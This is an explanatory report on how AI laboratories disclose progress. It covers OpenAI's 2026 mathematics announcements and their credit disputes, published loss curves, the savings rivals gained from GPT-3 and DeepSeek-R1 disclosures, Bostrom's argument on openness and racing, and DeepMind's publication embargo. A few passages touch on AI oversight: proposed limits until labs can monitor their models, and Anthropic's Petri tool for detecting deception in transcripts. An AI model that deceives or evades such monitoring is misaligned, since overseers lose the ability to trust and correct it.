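In 2026 OpenAI repeatedly announced mathematical results from models that the public could not use. These count as announcements about the models, even though OpenAI published the mathematics in full.

The first major result came in May, from the long-running internal model that later posted the PowerCool training method on GitHub. The model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in the plane grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI shared the disproof but did not release the model. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems, and that it had not been trained specifically for mathematics.

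Mathematicians could build on the proof without the model. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five later papers that used it, one of which disproved another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

*Ten advances* presented ten more results, by an internal version of a model called Astra, on problems ranging from sphere packing to quantum complexity. According to Quartz (2026), the results came with a 249-page manuscript and formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI licensed the Lean files for anyone to reuse and also released the model's own account of how it found each solution.

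OpenAI did not release the model, the prompts or the original reasoning, from which the model had reconstructed its narrations. Willison called the disclosure a decent level of transparency but wanted the prompts, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without success. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000, which Willison took as the price of each solution and *Scientific American* took as the total for all ten.

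The publicity around the ten results also misdescribed their novelty. OpenAI's first version of the post said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used other people's recent ideas. The sphere-packing proof depended on an argument first published in a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called this research misconduct. For the other result, the model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019 to construct a group (an algebraic structure) that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way.

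Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was milder than Miller. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, and he blamed a publicity operation that wanted to sound impressive. OpenAI then corrected the post. The same problem had come up after the result in May, when the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that very similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited. She said that for a human who knew of them, failing to credit them would be "professional malpractice".

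What a rival can learn from an announcement depends on how it describes the result. "Our model solved a problem on which nobody had made progress for ten years" and "our model combined two recent papers that nobody had thought to combine" are both impressive, but they describe different abilities. A competitor that believed the first version would have overestimated what Astra could do.

### A rumour and a Millennium Prize problem

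OpenAI's published timeline for the next result shows the effect of an existence proof unusually clearly. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether, under these equations, the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) proved that it can.

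OpenAI says it began on 1 September because it had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It assigned agents running an unreleased model to all the open ones, along with some easier questions. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier questions, a version of the Navier–Stokes problem for a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the new solution as a starting point. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

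So twice in one week, people redirected their effort after learning that something was possible, first from outside the company and then from within it. The rumour contained no mathematics and was inaccurate. It was about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity (the Euler equations) but had not solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI might have tried the problem soon anyway, because it had a new model that was doing unusually well on its tests, but by its own account it started that day partly because of the rumour.

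Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned more than the fact that a result was possible. According to Howlett in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the allegation is that OpenAI heard about the pair's progress and then used their method on the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof. OpenAI's solution to the Euler problem is very different from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof resembles their approach, which applies an external force to the fluid. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, first developed that approach.

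OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody looked at the pair's user data. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the laboratories' tools on unpublished work. Outsiders can't determine what happened. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't show where the idea came from.

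The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, said that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project is complete. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions, which would do serious long-term damage to the field. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory that could lose a lead of several months to a rumour has an incentive to conceal even the existence of its best work, and the public then learns less about what is coming.

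### Checking the proof and checking the model

OpenAI first announced its Navier–Stokes claim on a press call, before anyone outside the company had seen the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observes that the published version was narrower than the announcement. The paper specifies a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth external force. That satisfies the official wording of the problem, but a listener on the call could easily have imagined something broader. Once the paper and the Lean files were public, outsiders could check the claim themselves.

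Lean breaks a proof into steps small enough for a simple program to check. An author who has not yet proved a step can mark it with the word "sorry", and the files for Astra's ten results contained no such marks. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that takes little reading. Checking is much slower without a formal proof. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems in February, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

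In the largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from another internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Outsiders could evaluate every paper without access to the model. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI explained the error publicly.

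Readers can check whether a published proof is valid, but they cannot judge the model's general ability from it, because that depends on how the model would do across many tasks, most of which the announcement does not mention. Ten published proofs could come from a model that solves nearly everything, or from one that fails 99 times out of 100 and whose owner publishes only the successes. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave some of the missing information in October, when it said it had tried about 4,000 problems. That implies some success on about 9% of them. But readers have to trust OpenAI for the 4,000 figure, and 9% means little unless they know how hard the problems were and how OpenAI chose them.

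OpenAI released Astra about a month after the ten proofs came out, so outsiders could check what they had inferred about the model. When the proofs came out, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether Astra was a big jump over existing models, even in mathematics. Willison (2026) later relayed scores from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The released model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 on the firm's general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It did slightly better than Sol on coding.

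The released version may have differed from the one that wrote the proofs, and a large gain in one subject can have little effect on a general index. The proofs and the ability behind them were real, but anyone who inferred from them in August that OpenAI was about to lead on everything would have been wrong.

### Publishing the loss record

A laboratory can also disclose its progress by publishing a measurement over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did this on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a post that reports how well each of the company's base models (models fresh from pretraining) predicts text outside its training data.

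The measure is called pretraining loss, cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. The model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. For a text of N pieces, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N],

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came first, and so on. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of L. Pachocki's argument for the measure is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that later training mainly harnesses it.

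overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) relays the main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next piece (strictly, the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

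METR analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting two connected straight lines to data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. However, the second line covers only about nine months, so a few more models could change its slope considerably.

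A competitor can't learn from any of this how OpenAI did it. The improvement might come from more computing power, better data, a new architecture or a better optimiser, and the curve would look the same in each case. But the post does answer a question that had divided the field, which was whether pretraining had run out of gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as the first information from a closed laboratory to support the view that pretraining had not. A company that had been moving its budget away from pretraining now has a reason to move some of it back.

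Pachocki acknowledged in the post that publication gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but argued that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs the concern. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, defined partly in terms of loss, and commit not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Laboratories need a common measure to keep to a common limit, so some disclosure has to come first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for sharing the data despite the real disadvantage to itself.

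Anthropic replied within two weeks with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Second, it is easy to game. Third, a limit on loss would push laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict.

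OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own private code. Because the sample is private, the models are unlikely to have seen it in training, but outsiders can't verify the result by repeating the measurement, and other laboratories can't measure their models on the same scale. Curves published by two companies therefore show each company's trend, but not directly which company is ahead.

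Anthropic removed evidence from METR's study in November but published its loss curve in December. It seems to think a record of how fast its models improve is much less useful to rivals than details of how its staff and models produce the improvement. Judging by R1, that looks correct, at least where rivals already believe in the general approach.

### Early warning, racing and hype

The case for announcing early is that people outside the laboratories badly need the information. OpenAI said it published the Navier–Stokes proof because it was important to inform the world about the pace of progress and what to expect from coming models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a similar case, and proposes that laboratories report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their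 computing power.

Forecasts do go wrong when experts have only an announcement to go on. In July 2025, just after the olympiad results, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered, "Obviously not." He allowed that the remaining obstacles might soon be overcome, so this was a reasonable reading of the public evidence. Sixteen months later, as Mills reported, an Anthropic mathematician had proved the hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. The gold medal announcement gave experts one data point about a model they could not use. A dated loss curve would have shown them more about the speed of progress, though not which problems would be solved.

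Hype makes the warning less reliable, because a developer that exaggerates its small results will find it harder to get people to take a large one seriously. In October 2025, OpenAI staff promoted supposed breakthroughs by GPT-5 on Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president, deleted a post about the claims after a backlash, according to eWeek. The unit-distance result seven months later was genuine, but it met extra scepticism because of the earlier episode.

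Much of the information that would make announcements better warnings reveals little that the developer needs to keep secret. In August, OpenAI could have said how many problems Astra had attempted and given a clear figure for the cost per solution. A rival can do very little with a failure rate, but outsiders need it to judge whether a model can do something brilliant on demand or only occasionally.

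Racing is the more serious harm, and how much an announcement adds to it depends on who hears it. In 2020 Google and DeepMind could have built a model like GPT-3 but were not convinced that they should, so the news changed their plans. By late 2026 the leading companies were all spending heavily on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. News that these still work probably changes their plans only a little. An unexpected result, such as the invented laboratory's discovery that it could halve the cost of training, could still change them a lot.

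Governments and large companies that have not yet joined the race are roughly where Google was in 2020. They have the money but are not convinced that large models are worth building. A public warning is meant to reach them too. A ministry that sees OpenAI's loss curve might decide to regulate AI companies sooner or to pay for a large model of its own.

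## How much do papers, code and data speed up other developers?

An announcement may persuade a company or a ministry to build its own model, but its engineers then have to work out how. A paper, training code and data each save them part of that work. The best numbers on how much work they save come from Cottier's study of GPT-3 and the models that followed it between 2020 and 2022.

### What GPT-3's imitators saved

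Almost every developer Cottier studied published its hyperparameters, the settings a team chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. A team without good settings has to use computing time to search for them, usually by training many small models and looking for a pattern. Cottier estimated that OpenAI saved anyone replicating GPT-3 about 8% of the compute by publishing its settings, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 20%.

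He got there in four steps:

1. His own first guess was that the search takes 35% of the compute in such a project, with a range of 10% to 80%.
2. A researcher who had trained large models at an industry laboratory put it at about 10%, and was sure it lay between 1% and 30%.
3. Cottier gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own: (3 × 10% + 35%) / 4, or about 16%.
4. He halved the result, because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from the published settings of similar models.

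He estimated that the compute for OPT-175B, Meta's 2022 replication of GPT-3, cost $6 million (range $4–10 million). On that basis, the saving is about $440,000 (range $68,000 to $1.6 million).

This estimate is one analyst's guess corrected by one expert's guess, and its range is wide. But even the top of the range is only a fifth of the compute cost, so the paper did not make training GPT-3 affordable for teams that could not already afford it.

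Cottier also estimated the time saved, based on two replications. One was Meta's, and the other was GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model from EleutherAI, a research collective whose members mostly worked on it in their spare time.

| What the developer publishes | Time saved for EleutherAI | Time saved for Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 2 weeks (0–6 weeks) | No estimate |
| Training code | 2 months (1–6 months) | 2 weeks (1–6 weeks) |
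| Training data and the code to process it | 4 weeks (1–10 weeks) | No estimate |

The only actual saving came from the settings, which EleutherAI copied from GPT-3 because it could not afford its own search at that size. OpenAI did not publish the training code or data, so the code and data rows show what EleutherAI and Meta would have saved if it had.

To estimate the effect of the code, Cottier started from the length of each project. EleutherAI opened its code repository in December 2020 and released the model in February 2022, while Meta's training logbook covers about 11 weeks. He assumed that OpenAI's code would have saved EleutherAI a good part of the programming, but far from all of it, because every organisation has to adapt its training code to its own hardware. EleutherAI's reliance on part-time contributors also increases the estimate, since a full-time team would have done the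 same work in fewer weeks.

He based his estimate for data on The Pile, a text dataset that EleutherAI built for its own use. Removing duplicates alone took several days, and he guessed that building the whole dataset took at least ten times as long. EleutherAI then published The Pile, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. This may have saved Meta more than a week.

Cottier guessed that open access to the weights of GPT-3-like models sped up progress on applications by half a month (range: zero to two months), because many more people could try out prompts and fine-tuning. He did not think it noticeably sped up new frontier models. The first open model of GPT-3's size came out about two years after GPT-3, and by then Google and DeepMind had better models of their own.

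### Who gains most

The same code would have saved EleutherAI about four times as much time as it saved Meta, which had more engineers, with more experience, and could have done the work faster itself. The leading developers had even less to gain, since they already had private code that did the same job. Cottier was 90% confident that code published long after the original model speeds up their next models by no more than a month.

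Even if a weak team saves more time than a strong one, it may not catch up, because it still has to pay for processors. NVIDIA, which sells these processors, published Megatron, its code for training large language models, but did not release the model it had trained with that code. Megatron made the programming much easier. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 thought a high-school student could do the same with Megatron and enough money.

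Strong teams gain more when the published material contains an idea that is new to them. If the invented laboratory publishes its method for halving training costs, a rival about to spend $300 million saves $150 million by reading the paper, while a university group about to spend $10,000 saves $5,000. Cottier made the same exception, saying that code with a major efficiency improvement that was new even to the top developers would have mattered much more than anything he saw in his cases.

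Small disclosures also add up. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the team behind the open model BLOOM all built on Megatron, and each also drew on other people's papers and datasets. Cottier called this a diffusion cascade. His estimates cover one disclosure at a time, so they probably understate the effect of publishing as a general habit.

All these numbers come from a handful of projects in 2020–22, and AI models have become much better at writing code since then. EleutherAI spent more than a year turning descriptions of GPT-3 into efficient working code. By August 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's production code. A team with models like that can probably get from a paper to working code much faster, which would make papers more useful to a rival than they were in 2021 and published code less useful.

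### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

In a later case, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a detailed paper but withheld other parts, and many groups tried publicly to fill the gaps. According to *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025), DeepSeek outlined the recipe but did not release the recipe itself or the datasets. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replications, adds that the training settings were also missing.

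The paper does explain the reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a simple program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). GRPO then compares each answer's mark r with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. DeepSeek used this method to raise its R1-Zero model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school pupils, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

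The first replication came five days after R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes how a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on only 8,000 problems. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% on AIME and from 52.4% to 77.2% on MATH, an easier test. The group used an older algorithm instead of GRPO. Given how short five days is, much of the work may have been under way before DeepSeek published anything.

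Results like this one were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Later in 2025, researchers led by Rulin Shao at the University of Washington trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on a set of MATH problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Other families of models barely improved. Some of the gains in the early replications may have come from abilities that Qwen's models already had and that almost any such training would bring out.

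Within two weeks of R1's release, anyone could train with GRPO through a standard open-source library, according to *Open-R1*, a progress post from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A project called TinyZero had reproduced R1's tendency to stop and rethink its work in a model with 3 billion weights, for less than $30. These projects confirmed the principle, but none produced a model anywhere near as good as R1.

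Matching DeepSeek's scores took longer. On 17 March, eight weeks after R1, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO* (2025). *DAPO* says that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details and that others were still struggling to reproduce their results. When the team trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights using plain GRPO, the model scored 30 points on the AIME, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported from the same starting model. After four changes to the algorithm, the team reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

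One of the missing details was how to handle problems where all 16 answers are right or all are wrong. Every score in the formula above is then zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, and this happens more often as the model improves. The ByteDance team's program discarded such problems and drew new ones until it had a full batch of useful ones. This fix is simple once someone has pointed it out, but a team that doesn't know about it sees only that training has stalled. The ByteDance team released its code and data, so other developers didn't have to rediscover these changes.

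### What Open-R1 had to rebuild

Hugging Face set out to rebuild everything DeepSeek had withheld. The plan in its public repository, *Open R1* (2025), has three steps. The first is to reproduce the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The second is to reproduce the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably need large new datasets. The third is to go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through every training stage.

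DeepSeek did not release the 800,000 examples it had used to train its small models, so Hugging Face and others made their own. Zhang and colleagues list replacement datasets of 1,000 to 1.4 million examples. A 32-billion-weight model trained on the largest of these scored 72.7 on the AIME, almost the same as DeepSeek's 72.6.

But these replacements consist largely of reasoning that R1 generated. Teams could make them because they had R1's weights and could run the model as much as they liked. The open weights made up for much of the missing data, at least for distillation. They helped less with the reinforcement learning, where the ByteDance team had to work out the missing details by experiment.

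In early February 2025 Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Meyer to expect a first end-to-end demonstration of the training method within a few weeks. The project finished the first step on 26 May, 18 weeks after R1 came out. Its 7-billion-weight model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's on three of four tests and clearly lower on the fourth, a set of mathematics problems (89.0 against 93.5). The project's news list marks no later step as complete.

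Open-R1 was a public project with many volunteers, so its pace doesn't show how fast a determined competitor would have been. The ByteDance team did much of the second step in less than half the time. The details that DeepSeek withheld seem to have delayed a well-equipped team by weeks or a few months. Every group was also helped a great deal by the open weights of R1 and of the Qwen models they trained.

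### Methods that spread and methods that don't

Nobody seems to have measured directly how long a training method takes to spread, whether or not it is published. Individual cases vary a lot. The researcher Keller Jordan posted the optimiser Muon, with code, in late 2024. Moonshot AI had scaled it up to a sizeable model by February 2025, but DeepSeek did not release a flagship model that used it until April 2026, even though both companies had the same public access to the algorithm. A team about to spend heavily on a single training run may want to see a new optimiser work elsewhere first.

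Secret methods are harder to study, but their effects should show up as differences between companies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and split each model's score (transformed so that it can be added up) into parts:

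score = constant + b × log(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder.

The period effect captures improvements that reached everyone, and the company effect captures whatever lets one developer get more out of the same compute.

Improvements that reached everyone let a typical developer in late 2024 reach a score that would have needed 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023. The differences between companies were larger. Microsoft appeared to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek appeared to use it only 2.3 times as efficiently. These differences combine the effects of secret methods with those of good data, good engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers. Microsoft, for example, trained its small models largely on text that larger models had written.

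Efficiency gains did not matter very much at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to their training compute, which grew by a factor of roughly 5,000 over the period. Efficiency mattered a lot for less capable models, as the compute a major developer needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50.

If that is right, a published method does more to make last year's abilities cheap than to bring new competitors to the frontier. Cheap models with those abilities are the ones small companies, universities and criminals can afford. The result is limited because the data stop in March 2025, before developers put most of their effort into reinforcement learning, and because a multiple-choice exam is a poor measure of performance on long tasks. The period effect also does not separate published papers from researchers who changed jobs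 or ideas that several companies had independently.

Forecasters usually have to assume how much papers, code and data speed up other developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets might catch up with the leaders, treats every efficiency gain as available to everyone and describes this as a simplification. If leaders keep their best methods to themselves, the others catch up more slowly. In the model, they still catch up eventually as long as some progress is still shared.

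### Does openness tighten the race?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom gives the best-known argument that faster spread is dangerous. By openness he means releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought that its near-term effects would mostly be good. His worry concerns the last stage before someone builds AI far more capable than people, and it runs as follows:

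1. Developers differ in their algorithms, their computing power and their data. If everyone has the same algorithms, only the other two differences remain, so more developers end up close to the leader.
2. Making an advanced system safe may take extra time at the end. Bostrom imagines six months of work that a team can do only once the rest of the system is finished.
3. Safety may also cost performance. A safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.
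4. A leader two years ahead can accept either cost. A leader two months ahead who accepts it hands the lead to someone less careful.
5. The more developers there are near the front, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

Simple arithmetic supports the fifth step. If each developer near the front has a 10% chance of being reckless, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is reckless is 19% with two such developers and 65% with ten.

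Bostrom worried more about how openness might affect the size of the leader's lead than about whether it might bring advanced AI sooner, because he expected it to have only a modest effect on the speed of the field as a whole.

He raised several objections to it himself. One is that if dangerous systems are still far off, anything a laboratory publishes today will have spread by the time they arrive anyway, so publishing it now does not reduce the future leader's advantage. A laboratory could therefore publish early and stop later. This was a good reply in 2017, but it is much weaker now that developers' own models do a growing share of AI research. It also undermines one of the main reasons for openness, since a laboratory that plans to stop publishing at the critical moment has not really committed itself to sharing.

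Many people wanted that commitment because they feared a monopoly more than a race. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many were afraid that only a few people would build general AI and determine its values. Bostrom quotes OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk expressing a similar fear. Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he thought a world with many powerful, uncoordinated AI developers might be worse, for instance if a future weapon were much easier to use than to stop.

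If Mertens and colleagues are right that compute accounts for most of what makes a frontier model good, publishing methods lets in fewer new competitors than the first step of Bostrom's argument suggests, because most readers can't afford to use the methods at frontier scale. But the few companies that can afford it have broadly similar resources, so their private methods may be a large part of what separates them. Publishing those methods would remove that difference. Competition would then tighten among perhaps half a dozen developers, which is where Bostrom most feared it.

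His argument also holds only if the leader would use the lead to improve safety. A leader who would use it to go faster, or to gain power, is no safer for being two years ahead. Bostrom's strongest point on the other side is that outsiders can help correct a team's self-deception about safety. A team gets constant feedback on whether its system works and much less on whether it is safe, so it can more easily become over-optimistic about safety. He also thought that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose would have less reason to cut corners.

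Much of what outsiders need to know can be disclosed without instructions for building the model. Bostrom concluded that openness about safety techniques is good and that openness about goals and plans is generally welcome. He considered openness about capabilities a mixed case, because it helps society prepare but may also speed up the AI race. A laboratory can disclose all of these while keeping its training code private.

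### What outsiders can check

A paper alone lets readers judge whether a method makes sense and whether the authors chose fair tests, but checking the reported scores requires running the code or the model. Hugging Face could check the scores of R1's small models because it had the weights, and its results matched DeepSeek's to within one to three standard deviations. It had to guess how many answers per question DeepSeek had averaged on each test, because DeepSeek gave only a range of 4 to 64. On a contest with only 30 problems, that number can change the score by a few points.

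Published data let outsiders check whether a model's training set contains test questions, which a paper or weights alone don't allow. Light-R1's developers, who built one of the replications of R1, found that several of the open datasets contained questions from MATH-500, a standard set of test problems. A model trained on those datasets may have seen the answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, only two of the projects they reviewed reported properly removing test questions from their data. This makes some of the replications' mathematics scores less convincing. Outsiders can't look for the same mistake in a private dataset, which is a problem for anyone reading a benchmark table.

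Peer review can lead a developer to disclose some of this information. DeepSeek added a long supplement to the revised R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The supplement included statistics on the training data, results from DeepSeek's own safety tests, and the cost of the reasoning training, which was about $294,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

*Nature* had been less demanding a year earlier with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how proteins fit with other molecules, such as drugs. The paper came out on 8 May 2024 without the code. It described the algorithm in pseudocode, an outline of a program that a computer can't run. Scientists could instead use the model through a website, but only for non-commercial work. The website initially limited them to 10 predictions a day and allowed only a short list of small molecules.

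Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the paper, had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it. Without it, a reviewer could read the pseudocode for errors, ask whether the comparison with older programs was fair, and look at the authors' own results, but could not run the model on hundreds of new proteins to see how often it failed. The website's restrictions made it hardest to check the claim that mattered most to drug developers, which was about how new drug-like molecules bind to proteins.

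More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. *Nature* defended its decision, arguing in part that companies might otherwise not publish at all and that biological software can raise security concerns. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November and made the weights available to academics on request.

By then Baidu, ByteDance and the American start-up Chai Discovery had built their own models from the published description. Withholding the code delayed independent checking for six months, but well-funded competitors needed only about four months or slightly longer to build something similar. This kind of partial disclosure therefore does little to help a company slow its competitors, and it considerably harms science.

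Some code is useful for safety but of little use for building more capable models, so developers can share it without helping their rivals much. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for testing language models, in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model holds long simulated conversations with another and a third checks the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour. With shared tools, a university can run the same test on several companies' models and get comparable results. A developer could in principle train a model to do well on a public test without making it any safer, so evaluators still need some private tests.

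### DeepMind's embargo

In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70% chance that the top three developers would become more closed about publishing their research. He thought they had a strong incentive to publish, because they compete for researchers and researchers like to publish, but he expected commercial interests to outweigh it. Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a laboratory known for its papers becoming more closed.

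In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported new publication rules at DeepMind, citing seven current and former researchers. DeepMind now holds generative AI papers it considers "strategic" for six months before release, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to the article as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's large language models, in 2017.

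The motive was mainly commercial. Sources told the newspaper that the rules were meant to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Iris.ai CEO Anita Schjøll Abildgaard doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold so readily under such rules. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing.

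An embargo slows rivals whatever the reason for it, so someone persuaded by Bostrom might welcome DeepMind's six-month embargo. The delay is serious if a method is new to everybody, but trivial if other companies are about to find it. The rules apparently covered more than training methods, though. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a claim that DeepMind also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Papers like these show users and safety researchers what to watch out for and teach rivals almost nothing about training.

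Other companies have also begun keeping research private. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* lists this as one of the things now slowing the field, because ideas no longer pass as freely between laboratories.

If researchers value publishing as much as Cottier and Bostrom thought, DeepMind's publication rules should have made it harder to recruit and keep staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki that could be read as confirming this. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all such hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the decline coincided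 with the tighter publication rules.

The data show only that the departures and the publication rules coincided in time. The comparison starts two years before the newspaper reported the rules, and the figures cover only the start and end of the period, so they can't show whether departures sped up afterwards. Current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. The destinations also fit poorly with the theory that people left because of the publication rules. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither company publishes how it trains its best models.

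Those departures also spread methods. Bostrom listed the movement of staff alongside papers and code as a channel for ideas, and staff take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Confidentiality agreements limit what a former employee may pass on, but someone who spent three years training Gemini still knows which approaches are a waste of time.

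## What does limited access to a finished model achieve?

A developer that keeps its training methods private can still let outsiders use the finished model. It can start with a few people it trusts, watch what happens and widen access later. The developer hopes these early users will find problems, and perhaps fix them, before everyone else gets access.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so in February it described the model publicly but released only a small version. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, and that OpenAI did not adopt what it called "staged release" until May.

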